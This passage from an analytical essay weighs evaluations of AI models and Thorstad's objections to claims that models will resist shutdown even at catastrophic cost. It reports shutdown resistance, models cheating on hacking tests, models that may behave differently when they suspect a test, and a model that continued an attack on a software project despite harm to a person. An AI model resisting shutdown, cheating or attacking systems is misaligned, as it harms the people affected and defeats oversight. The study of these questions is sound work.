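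Both the high and the low rates are open to doubt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that the exercise was an alignment test, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right.

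Other work by the institute is less alarming. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of any of the four models they tested sabotaging safety research. In a separate analysis of hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not do so more often. It concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model. We would not expect such large differences between models of similar ability from the usefulness of certain means alone.

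### Whether the evidence is too thin

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and doesn't expect critics to deny that some future ones will too. The dispute is about a further step, that leading systems will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results don't support it:

- Nothing in the test would have caused significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.
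- It was one study of one task.
- Once the instructions asked for compliance, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky, and most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance.

The second objection is now somewhat weaker. The *ShutdownMod* tests also found incomplete compliance with shutdown requests, and the July attack and its replays show models from two developers pursuing a different means in a different kind of task. The replays are also relevant to the first objection, because Mythos 5 continued when its summary made clear that it would harm a real person. But attacking a software project is different from resisting shutdown, and harming one person is very far from a catastrophe that the model itself would have reason to avoid.

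The third objection is right about the results after the instructions changed, but under the original wording the three most capable models all resisted most of the time. The fourth shows that people can prevent the behaviour when they foresee the conflict and say which goal comes first, but the institute's testers did not foresee it. Thorstad could fairly answer that a request to stop a catastrophe would be unusually clear and well explained, and that models have so far responded well to such requests. The experiments make it credible that models will pursue harmful means of completing ordinary tasks, but they give little direct support to the claim about catastrophes.

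### Comparing inconsistency with behaviour

We can't use the gap between answers and actions in the replays to test whether less consistent models attack more, because the gap already includes the attack rate. If a model always says that an attack would be harmful, the gap is the share of runs in which it attacks. Opus 5.5 has no gap because it never attacked, so we can't infer from this whether its beliefs and preferences are coherent in general.

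Scores from separate studies avoid that circularity but are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were about equally inconsistent in Ford and colleagues' tests on travel and housing. In the 100 exercises, only Opus 4.8 attempted delivery, although both models often continued the attack in the replays. Two models are too few to reveal a relationship, and consistency about flights may be only weakly related to consistency about whom it is acceptable to harm. A better test would be to train copies of one model to different levels of consistency, without changing what they are rewarded for achieving, and run them all through the same exercises.
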